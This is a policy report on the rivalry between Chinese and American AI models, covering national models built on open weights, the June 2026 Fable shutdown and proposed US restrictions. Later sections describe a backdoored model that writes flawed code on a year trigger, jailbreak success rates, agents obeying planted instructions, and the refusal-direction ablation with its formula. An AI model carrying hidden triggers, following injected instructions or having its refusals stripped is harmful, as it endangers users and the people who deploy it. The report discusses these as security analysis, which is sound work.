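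Anysphere's financial relationship with Moonshot is less clear than Airbnb's or DoorDash's. Willison (2026) quotes Moonshot's statement that Cursor used Kimi through the American host Fireworks AI, as part of an "authorized commercial partnership". This implies Anysphere paid Fireworks, but nobody has said how much of the money, if any, reached Moonshot. Kimi K2.5's licence requires large commercial products to display the model's name, according to BestHub's *Is Cursor’s Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?*. Robinson replied that the arrangement with Fireworks complied with the licence.

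### Could Anysphere have managed without Kimi?

Anysphere could not have built Composer 2 in this way from a closed model such as Claude. Open weights let a company with many users and good training tasks, but no large base model, produce a competitive model within months. Composer 2.5's standard version cost $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, a sixteenth of Claude Fable 5.2's current prices, though the faster version that Cursor used by default cost six times as much.

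It is harder to say whether Anysphere needed a Chinese model. American open models existed, but Bot Mutiny reports that the best of them came tenth, behind six Chinese models, in the most recent independent ranking the committees had seen. With a weaker model, Anysphere would probably have needed more training or accepted a worse result. This supports the claim that Chinese models change who can build things, because Kimi made the work easier, but it doesn't show that Anysphere had no alternative.

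Later events suggest that Kimi was partly a stopgap. Anysphere began training models with Elon Musk's SpaceX in April, and SpaceX bought the company for $60 billion in August, according to Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*. In July the two had released Grok 4.5, their first joint model. By November, Cursor had told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", as Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports.

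Cursor became Grok Build on 30 November and still offers some open-weight models, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Moving away from Kimi took a few months and a huge supply of SpaceX's chips, which most start-ups could not count on. The move will also test dependence on Chinese models better than any company's estimate. If Cursor's models become more expensive or worse once they no longer build on Chinese weights, those weights mattered a great deal.

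Composer 2 also doesn't fit well with Luong's software loop, in which outsiders' improvements are used in the next Chinese model. Moonshot gained publicity and could read how Anysphere trained Composer 2, but the finished model is closed. Cursor has meanwhile helped train Grok, a family of American models. Airbnb's fine-tuned Qwen contributes even less to the loop, because Alibaba doesn't see the model or the support cases.

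Other American companies build on several families of open models at once. Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, released a tool in 2025 that helps customers adapt open models, including eight from Qwen. A business like this needs open weights but can survive losing any one supplier.

### What closed American models discovered

In October and November 2026, closed American models settled several problems that researchers had worked on for decades. On 26 October, OpenAI released an AI-made refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, along with a computer-checked proof. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) describes the release in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the puzzle of making each of $n$ statements true or false so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves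 three statements. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve the hardest cases must grow exponentially with $n$. Many proofs that other problems are hard had relied on it.

An internal Claude model found the central method of Anthropic's own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), ten days earlier without human input. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI released an AI-generated proof in November that multiplying two very large $n$-by-$n$ tables of numbers takes about $n^{2.25}$ operations and no fewer. The best earlier method took about $n^{2.37}$, and many researchers had expected the answer to be $n^2$.

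These results meet the test of invention much more clearly than anything the House committees found, but none of them came from a Chinese model. AI supplied the ideas, and the results answer questions that nobody had been able to answer.

OpenAI and Anthropic produced these results themselves, Anthropic with a model that no customer could use. A third case, however, suggests that closed models need not concentrate discovery inside a few companies. On 23 November, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had also been open for decades. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, they credited the main ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released six days before, and said they had checked, simplified and explained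 them. They needed access to one of the most capable models, but not its weights.

Chinese models might have been able to make such discoveries, even though none appears on this list. OpenAI chose to spend computing power on famous problems and released hundreds of results at once in October. Chinese developers have fewer chips and may have preferred to use them for customers. Still, the most striking examples came from elsewhere, which is some evidence against the view that cheap open models have already transformed discovery.

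### When a cheaper model is good enough

A lag of a few months matters much more for some kinds of innovation than for others. Mathematicians need only one proof of a theorem, so nobody gets credit for a model that could have found it three months later. Airbnb's guests, however, would hardly notice if the model answering their questions were three months behind the best.

A cheap model can sometimes make up for lower ability by trying more often. If a model has a chance $p$ of solving a problem in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in $n$ attempts is

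$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If a strong model proves a theorem in one of every ten attempts on average, ten attempts give it a 65 per cent chance of success. A weaker model with a fourteenth of those odds, the difference CAISI measured between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, would succeed about once in 127 attempts and need about 133 for the same chance. The weaker model would be cheaper overall if each attempt cost less than about a thirteenth as much. Some, but not all, Chinese models are that much cheaper than American flagships.

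The calculation assumes that a computer can check whether an answer is correct, as it can with a formal proof. If a mathematician had to read all 133 attempts, the stronger model would be far cheaper. Attempts by the same model are also not fully independent. A model that lacks a necessary idea may fail no matter how many attempts it makes.

The most capable models therefore have a clear advantage on problems that need a new idea, especially where nobody can check answers automatically. Cheap, adaptable models are the better choice for companies that need to repeat a task millions of times, keep their data private or change how the model behaves. That work can still produce new products, as Composer 2 shows, but they tend to be specialised, and outsiders seldom see enough of them to judge how new they are.

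Many projects will need both. Dunivin's study used an OpenAI coding agent running GPT-5.5 to compile the list of language models and write the rules for recognising authors' names. DeepSeek V4 Flash then labelled the 3,000 training passages. SciBERT, a 2019 model small enough to run cheaply over millions of sentences, labelled the rest.

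## What does the rivalry mean for countries without frontier developers?

Singapore, Japan and Uganda have no company that trains frontier models, but local developers in all three have made their own models by retraining open weights from abroad. The retraining can cost very little, and nobody can take the finished model away. A closed model can suddenly become unavailable, as customers everywhere saw in June 2026. The three countries still rely on others for the next base model and for chips.

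### Retraining someone else's weights

Developers of a national model usually start by continuing the pretraining of an existing model on text in local languages, as Anysphere did with Kimi on code. They then fine-tune the model to follow instructions.

AI Singapore, a national research programme, builds its Sea-Lion models for South-East Asian languages on open models from American and Chinese companies. Only some versions use Qwen, although Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes Sea-Lion as built on it. According to *OpenSeal* (2026), a paper about another South-East Asian model, AI Singapore has also used Llama and Gemma. It gave a Gemma version about 500 billion tokens of extra training in 11 languages, and a Qwen version about 100 billion tokens in seven. The newest release, described in AI Singapore's *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), uses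 Nemotron 3 from the American company Nvidia.

The table compares the continued pretraining of two of the new Sea-Lion models with that of Uganda's Sunflower. The costs are based on an assumed rental price of $3 an hour for each Nvidia H200 chip.

| Model | Base | Extra text | Chip-hours | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunflower 32B | Qwen 3 | 0.75 billion characters | 64 | About $190 |
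| Sea-Lion v4.8 30B | Nemotron 3 | 150 billion tokens | 3,655 | About $11,000 |
| Sea-Lion v4.8 120B | Nemotron 3 | 33.5 billion tokens | 5,973 | About $18,000 |

These costs leave out later training stages, failed attempts, salaries and collecting the text, which probably cost far more than the chips. Even so, a university department could afford them. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 took about 470 times as many chip-hours as the larger Sea-Lion model's continued pretraining.

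On AI Singapore's own test of South-East Asian languages, the smaller model's overall score rose from 46.1 to 51.6 and the larger one's from 49.3 to 63.4. AI Singapore probably chose Nemotron for its reasoning and coding skills, which it wanted to preserve, and for its low running costs. The smaller version uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion weights per token.

The choice made the model less efficient in some languages. AI Singapore kept Nvidia's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, because replacing it would have meant changing some of the base model's weights too. For Khmer, Lao and Tamil, Nvidia's tokenizer produces about five times as many tokens as the previous Sea-Lion tokenizer. The model can therefore take in only about a fifth as much text in these languages at once, and a host that charges by the token would charge about five times as much for the same document.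 AI Singapore warns that more training text cannot fully make up for this.

In Japan, the e-commerce group Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 in March 2026 as the country's largest model. People who inspected its configuration files found that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. Geniac, the Japanese government's AI programme, paid part of the cost and also funded a model that Abeja built on Qwen. The files don't show why Rakuten chose DeepSeek, but the choice let it avoid paying for V3's $5.6 million final training run and the research that made that run so cheap. V3's mixture-of-experts design also keeps running costs down.

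### Sunflower's move from Qwen to Gemma

Ugandans speak about 40 languages, most of which have little text online. *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025) describes how Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, gathered text by scanning out-of-print books, digitising dictionaries and transcribing more than 500 hours of talk shows from a local radio station. After removing duplicates, the team had about 750 million characters, roughly the length of 1,500 novels.

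They continued Qwen 3's pretraining on this text, then fine-tuned the model on translations and conversations. It still made up facts and sometimes repeated itself endlessly, so they trained it further on pairs of good and bad answers.

The test of Sunflower used 100 sentences, on subjects from banking to childbirth, which professional translators put into 31 languages. The main score, chrF, measures how many short runs of characters a machine translation shares with the professional one, with 1 for a perfect match. Averaged over translation to and from English, Sunflower 32B scored 0.40 and the original Qwen model 0.19. For translation into English, Sunflower scored 0.435, against 0.408 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.354 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. It was the best model tested in 24 of the 31 languages.

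Sunflower did much worse on general knowledge. On multiple-choice questions in Luganda, Kinyarwanda and Swahili, it averaged 41.7 per cent, against 64.8 for GPT-4o. The original Qwen model scored 28.2, hardly better than guessing among four options. The extra training taught Sunflower to translate these languages well, but left it with much less knowledge and reasoning ability in them than a large closed model has.

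China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, calls Qwen a practical choice for Sunbird AI because it is cheap and performs well. Sunbird AI has since used Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work, according to *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Gemma's smaller models cost about as much to train as Qwen 3, but they fit on phones and need less computing power to run. Developers can also train them on both speech and text, which is important where many people cannot read.

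There were already signs of Gemma's strengths in Sunbird AI's own tests. A Gemma 2 model with 9 billion weights and no extra training averaged 38 per cent on the knowledge questions. In Swahili it scored 50.2 per cent, slightly more than Sunflower 32B, which has over three times as many weights.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Like the later 5.2 versions, they shared one underlying model, and only Fable, which had stronger safeguards, was for general use.

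Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from both models. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

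The order made no exception for allies. British customers lost access too, although the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch.

The US government first eased the restrictions on 26 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption covered a list of American companies and agencies, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but did not apply to Fable. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported both restrictions. For a few days, most of the world could use neither company's newest model.

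The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists further promises, including computing power for government research and early government access to new models that advance abilities relevant to national security. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

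Anthropic says that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the one working attack in Amazon's report. If Anthropic is right, the order took Fable away from users around the world but left this ability available in a Chinese model.

Nobody knows how many customers moved to Chinese models during those 19 days. Chinese models' share of European traffic on OpenRouter nearly quadrupled in the year to summer 2026, but much of that growth may have come before June, and some may be due to Kimi K3, which launched two weeks after Fable returned. Fable's customers could also switch to older Claude models or GPT-5.5. A useful test would track which models customers who used Fable between 9 and 12 June switched to during the shutdown, and whether they came back. The shutdown could also have had a lasting effect that traffic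 data would miss, if companies kept using Fable but set up an open model as a backup.

### Was access to Fable an export?

The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) explains that the department regularly sends such letters to stop sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Anthropic's letter was unusual because it covered every foreign national in the world.

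The Commerce Department gave two legal grounds for the controls, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a power to put temporary controls on new technologies that are essential to national security. The second was a rule about goods that might reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. That rule does not seem to justify cutting off civilian users elsewhere, such as a hospital in Nairobi.

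The department also had to treat access to a model as an export. American law counts the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable receives only its answers, not its weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that, under the department's own guidance, potential access to a technology alone is not a release.

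The government could reply that distillation lets customers use enough of Fable's answers to train a rival model. The same essay counters with a comparison to ordinary software. The rules on deemed exports do not cover the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though engineers can laboriously work out the human-readable source code from it. By that logic, the possibility of distillation would not make Fable's answers an export either.

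An American company with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before the controls ended. Lifting the controls did not settle whether the department had the power to impose them, and there is similar doubt about its November rule on rented chips. A foreign government that plans to run public services on a closed American model has to assume that Washington might try to impose such controls again.

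### What a supplier can take away

The June order shows the risk of relying on a closed service. Open weights remove that risk but leave others.

| What a country relies on | Who could cut it off | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| A closed model through an API | The developer or its government | Service stops at once |
| A downloaded model on a foreign company's cloud | The cloud company or its government | Service stops until the user finds another host |
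| A downloaded model on local chips | No outside supplier | It keeps working but grows out of date |
| Future versions of an open model | The developer or its government | Users have to change to another model family |
| New AI chips | Mainly the US government | Existing chips keep working, but expansion slows or stops |

Local owners must still follow the licence terms and maintain their machines, but Alibaba could not switch off Sunflower even if Beijing ordered it to.

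China's strongest form of control over people who run its models themselves is therefore the supply of future versions, which Beijing is considering limiting. How much that would hurt depends on the next-best open model. On 3 December 2026, by Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed model and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. If China published nothing more, and American open models kept the same distance from the leaders, users of the largest open models would eventually lose

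$$177 - 93 = 84 \text{ days}$$

of progress. They would also have to repeat their adaptations on a new base. The loss would be much greater if American companies stopped publishing too, because every downloaded model would then fall another year behind with each year that passed. For a smaller model such as Sunflower, Gemma and Nemotron already offer alternatives.

Chips give Washington influence even over countries that use only Chinese models. AI Singapore and Sunbird AI both trained models on Nvidia chips. Small national models need few chips, but a country that wanted to train a model from scratch, or offer one to millions of people, would need many more. According to analysts cited in *What is WAICO?*, in the Financial Express, a country's power over AI depends on whether it has chips, can train models itself, can use the newest ones that others have finished, and has a say in setting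 standards. Open weights help mostly with access to finished models, and the United States still dominates much of the rest.

### What Washington and Beijing offer

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for exporting complete sets of American AI technology to partner countries. In an executive order that month, he told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to offer packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications. Government loans and guarantees could then help foreign buyers pay for the packages the department selected.

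Such a package might suit a government planning a national data centre, but it is a poor fit for a team like Sunbird AI, which needed eight chips for eight hours. More than a year after the plan, Munga finds that developers in Africa and elsewhere are moving from closed American models to open Chinese ones, so the programme has not reversed that trend.

American companies have competed for the same users without the programme. Google gives away Gemma's weights and has worked with African universities on WAXAL, an open collection of speech data. Google Translate covers more than 240 languages, and Meta's translation project supports over 50 African ones, according to The Star's *Africa emerges as new arena in US-China competition over artificial intelligence* (2026).

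The US diplomatic project is Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. China's is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai.

| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Began | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Legal form | Non-binding declaration | International organisation under a treaty |
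| Main purpose | Secure supply chains | Cooperation on AI and its governance |
| Participants | US and nine others signed the latest declaration | 38 founding members |
| Progress by mid-November 2026 | Five working groups proposed | Approved by China's legislature, not yet fully operating |

Pax Silica's documents never name China, but The Free Press Journal's *What Is Pax Silica?* (2026) says observers widely see it as a response to China's hold over critical minerals and chip supply. The United States signed a second declaration on 15 November with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the declaration. The proposed working groups would cover pro-innovation policies, AI use in important industries, supply chains and safe locations for them, and security.

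Singapore's membership has not exempted it from American chip controls. The Commerce Department's new licence requirement for advanced chips took effect there four days after Singapore signed.

Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) agreement on 16 July, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* also lists Brazil, Malaysia, Kenya and South Africa. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, followed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

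China's legislature approved the world AI cooperation agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported on 10 November that China was the first founding member to approve it and that the organisation was still preparing to become fully operational.

Xi has promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years, along with centres to help them apply AI. Even if all the places went to WAICO's 37 other members, each would get about 27 a year. That could help a small ministry but won't transform a country's workforce. WAICO cannot give its members the American chips they may want. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia face the same licence requirement as Singapore.

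### Does using a model bring political alignment?

Many people in Washington and Beijing believe that countries will gradually align with whoever supplies their AI. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate in 2025 that America had to win the race to spread AI as well as the race to innovate. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that China's attempt to lead on AI rules would gain little support if its models were not popular. Lim and Wen expect the countries that produce the world's AI systems to gain leverage over countries that depend on those systems.

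The membership lists seem to support this view, but countries' choice of models does not. None of the first 37 countries to sign the WAICO agreement signed Pax Silica's November declaration, so governments are sorting themselves into two groups. Yet Japan and Singapore both signed with Washington, although Japan had helped pay for models built on DeepSeek and Qwen, and Singapore's national programme had used Qwen. Uganda was not among WAICO's first 37 signatories, despite Sunflower. The Hewlett Foundation, an American charity, and IDRC, a Canadian development agency, funded Sunflower.

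Older ties could explain much of WAICO's membership. Russia and Cuba were close to Beijing long before Chinese AI models such as Qwen existed. By March 2025, 52 African countries had signed infrastructure agreements with China, and Chinese companies had won more than $700 billion in engineering work in Africa over a decade, according to *The United States, China, and AI Competition in Africa*, an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs. A government that owes China money for railways and phone networks has reasons to join a Chinese organisation whether or not its programmers use Chinese models.

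The developers' behaviour is also evidence against strong alignment with either country. AI Singapore has moved between American and Chinese base models, and Sunbird AI turned to Gemma when it suited phones and speech better. Both could reuse their texts and tests with the new model, and assembling these had taken more effort than the training runs. Munga concludes that African developers "are choosing what China offers", and that they might choose differently if American companies offered something competitive.

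These are only a few projects, run by skilled teams that publish their work. A ministry that buys a Chinese model together with Huawei's cloud, staff training and a maintenance contract would find it harder to switch suppliers, and its officials might be more reluctant to offend Beijing. Political influence is most likely to appear in such contracts, though the same would be true of a complete American package. To show that the models themselves change a government's politics, researchers would need to find that governments that adopted them later moved closer to China, on matters such as technical standards, than similar governments that did not.

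## Should Washington restrict Chinese models or build rivals to them?

Washington has good reasons to keep Chinese models out of sensitive government work. A general ban is much harder to justify, because attackers anywhere in the world could still use the weights that are already public, and that is the best-documented danger. American open-weight rivals would reduce dependence on China more directly, but few companies can earn enough from a free model to pay for one near the frontier.

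### Which risks remain on American servers?

Critics of Chinese models often mix complaints about Chinese online services with complaints about the models themselves. Running DeepSeek's weights on a server in Virginia avoids some of these problems but not others.

| Alleged risk | On a Chinese app or API | On American servers |
|---|---|---|
| Data reaching China | Yes | Only if other software, or a hijacked agent, sends it |
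| Political censorship | Yes | Partly, though retraining can reduce it |
| Hidden faults | Possible | Possible |
| Weak safeguards | The developer can add filters | Whoever holds the weights can remove the safeguards |
| Use by China's military | Does not depend on American users | Does not depend on American users |

Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report On DeepSeek* (2025) summarises a congressional finding that DeepSeek's chatbot collects users' chat history, device details and typing patterns and sends them to China, as DeepSeek acknowledges. A file of weights can't open a network connection, so running the model on an American host avoids this problem. However, some file formats for weights can carry program code. According to Uren, DoorDash therefore accepts only secure formats and checks each file's cryptographic hash, a value that changes if anyone alters the file.

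The evidence on censorship is more mixed. The same congressional investigation found that DeepSeek's chatbot altered or suppressed 85 per cent of answers on politically sensitive topics. That figure is for the app, where DeepSeek can also filter replies after the model writes them. In tests published in September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. It later found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking censored heavily in Chinese but much less in English, Spanish and Arabic.

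Further training can weaken the censorship. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained R1 with about 40,000 prompts on some 300 topics that China censors, then published the new weights. Political bias hardly matters when Airbnb summarises complaints about holiday lets, but it would matter a great deal in a news service or a school.

### Could a model hide a fault?

A developer could train a model to behave well until it meets a particular trigger. Anthropic researchers built such models in 2024. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted flaws when the prompt gave it as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

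Nobody has shown publicly that a Chinese company has deliberately built security flaws into a model. The nearest evidence is a November 2025 test by the American security firm CrowdStrike, which ran the raw weights of DeepSeek's R1 without the company's online filters. R1 wrote code with serious flaws 19 per cent of the time, and 27 per cent of the time when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was more likely a side effect of political training than deliberate sabotage. In either case, running the model on American servers would not remove the fault.

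Ordinary testing is bad at finding rare triggers. If a trigger appears in one prompt in ten million, testers who try a million random prompts have about a 10 per cent chance of finding it. Airbnb's models process about 330,000 conversations and cases a day, so the trigger would appear by accident about once a month. An attacker who knew the trigger could also type it into a support message.

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China warn that ordinary evaluations may miss such differences in Chinese models. Uren finds the warning vague because any AI system may contain faults that are hard to detect. That is fair, but the developer's government still matters, because Beijing could press Alibaba to plant a fault in a way it could not press Google.

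Restricting what the model may do can limit the damage even if the company never finds the fault. DoorDash told the committees that it treats its models' inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. A model that can only draft a reply for an employee to approve can do much less harm than one with access to payments. Such restrictions also help against a more common weakness, which is obeying malicious instructions planted in material the model reads. In CAISI's 2025 tests, agents built on a May 2025 version of R1 were 12 times as likely to do this as agents built on American models, though the figure may not describe current Chinese models.

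### Safeguards that anyone can remove

CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get round a model's refusals. With it, the same version of R1 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build attacks on software. The institutes had switched off system-level safeguards on the closed American models in the Kimi K3 tests, so those results can't be used to compare how often the two countries' models refuse requests.

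Better refusals would in any case do little to stop a determined attacker who has the weights. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a way to remove them without retraining. While a model reads a prompt, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length one, the difference is a direction $\hat r$ that points towards refusal. They then removed that component from every list $x$ inside the model:

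$$x' = x - (x \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r$$

In two dimensions, suppose the refusal direction is $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $x = (2, 1)$. Multiplying their matching entries and adding gives 2, so the method subtracts $2\hat r = (1.2, 1.6)$ from $x$. This leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, which has no component in the refusal direction. The method worked on 13 models, including Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, so safeguards can be removed from American models as well as Chinese ones.

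The House committees estimate that stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model would cost a few thousand dollars in compute. They add that, according to an American developer, the model builds complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees conclude that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. Narrowing the lag from six months to five would be a modest change, and Epoch AI still measured a lag of six to seven months. The greater concern is that attackers can now download abilities at about the level that Anthropic withheld from the public.

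In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the committees, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Banning American companies from using Chinese models would not prevent this kind of attack, because it works whether or not the victim uses Chinese AI.

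Developers can try to make a model less able to attack by leaving dangerous material out of its training, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in October that removing cyberattack material cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 per cent to 81 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for its predecessor. The filtering more than halved Kimi's odds of success, from about 9.5 to 4.3, but left them almost nine times as high as the older model's. Hacking draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot wants to improve, so filtering may work better in biology, where dangerous knowledge is easier to separate from useful knowledge.

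### Military use

Reuters reviewed Chinese military procurement records in October 2025 and found about a dozen tenders from People's Liberation Army units that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen. The tenders are strong evidence of the army's interest, but they don't show that it has put the models into service. The US government put Zhipu, now Z.ai, on its Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, and the House report has an annex on the company's links to the army's cyber force.

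This does not by itself make it dangerous for DoorDash to run Qwen, because the army would have the model anyway and DoorDash pays Alibaba nothing. But an American company that pays a Chinese developer for API access may be funding a military supplier.

China's military can also use American open models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although the licence forbade it. CNAS (2026), a Washington think-tank report, distinguishes the Chinese state's direct use of AI from the dependence and security problems that come with the spread of Chinese AI abroad. Restrictions on American buyers can affect only the second.

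### The order against DeepSeek

The main federal measure in force is a Department of Homeland Security order that covers only DeepSeek and requires civilian agencies to stop buying the company's products and remove them from their systems. MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* reports that Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed it on 24 July 2026, although CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates his letter to 26 June. The public learned of it in October. Defence and intelligence systems come under separate rules.

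The order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek (IBTimes UK, *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems*, 2026). Most of the department's reasons concern DeepSeek's own services, such as its servers in China and security flaws in its iPhone app. Those reasons do not apply to an American contractor that runs the weights on its own machines, which leaves the arguments about hidden vulnerabilities and biased or harmful answers. CyberScoop notes that some of the privacy concerns could apply to American models too.

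Even so, the government can sensibly be stricter than Airbnb. Agencies hold records that a foreign intelligence service would want, and they have plenty of other models to choose from. Stricter rules would probably disrupt little work. In 2025 the Agriculture Department told FedScoop that it had recorded one attempt to use DeepSeek, which it had blocked (*Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it's happened*).

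Agencies that want an exception must explain why they need the product and how they would reduce the risk. According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), requests were due within 60 days of the order. Counting from 24 July, the deadline was 22 September, four weeks before the public notice. A contractor that first heard of the order in October may therefore have been too late to ask its agency to request an exception.

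### The House proposals

The House committees want to go much further. Yeni Şafak, a Turkish newspaper, gives a detailed account of their 12 recommendations, which fall roughly into these areas:

| Area | What the committees propose |
|---|---|
| Federal work | Ban Chinese-developed models from government systems and contract work |
| Critical infrastructure | Remove them from sensitive functions and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them |
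| Disclosure | Set a standard for recording a model's origin and create an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models in a product |
| Security | Share intelligence on AI threats, report AI-related attacks and set up a board to investigate the worst |
| Distillation | Penalise unauthorised copying and examine American sales of training data to Chinese laboratories |
| Alternatives | Fund American open-weight models and make them easier to obtain abroad |
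| Allies | Agree common standards |

None of this is law, and the committees did not establish that Chinese models had caused a cyberattack or leak at the three companies they investigated.

The report compares Chinese AI with Huawei's network equipment. The House Intelligence Committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying its cheap equipment, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. The comparison works for tracing Chinese models, because a company can rename a model and put it into another product without disclosing its origin. It works less well for replacing them, since DoorDash expects to need six months at most and no one has to remove equipment from radio masts.

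Disclosure is the most useful of the proposed restrictions, because a hospital cannot judge a model it does not know it is using. But the rule needs a workable definition of a Chinese model. In 2025 Nvidia released OpenReasoning-Nemotron, which it made by training Qwen models on answers written by DeepSeek's R1. The developer is American, but the base models and training examples are Chinese. A bill of materials could list all of this, while a ban would have to classify the model as either Chinese or not.

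False declarations would also be hard to catch. Users discovered from Rakuten's published files that its model was built on DeepSeek's, but a company that offers only an API can keep such files private. Regulators would need the power to inspect them.

### Blacklists and penalties for copying

In 2025 the Trump administration considered other ways to discourage the use of Chinese models. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, one was to put Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access to their models without a licence. Another was an order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.

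Z.ai's experience suggests that putting a Chinese developer on the Entity List does not keep Americans from using its models. The list mainly restricts what Americans send to a company, and Z.ai's weights remained available to American users after its listing. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) reasonably calls it puzzling to apply export controls to something Americans import. A listing can still discourage joint work, since an American engineer who sends controlled technology to a listed developer may need a licence.

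Making hosts liable would have a larger effect. Few companies can run a model as large as Kimi K3, so most American users of the largest Chinese models depend on a small number of cloud providers. If those providers became liable for faults they cannot detect, many would probably drop Chinese models even without a formal ban. Small models that fit on one chip would be much harder to restrict this way.

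Congress is also considering penalties for distillation. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would have the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models and consider blacklisting or sanctioning them, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) linked six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, to distillation campaigns.

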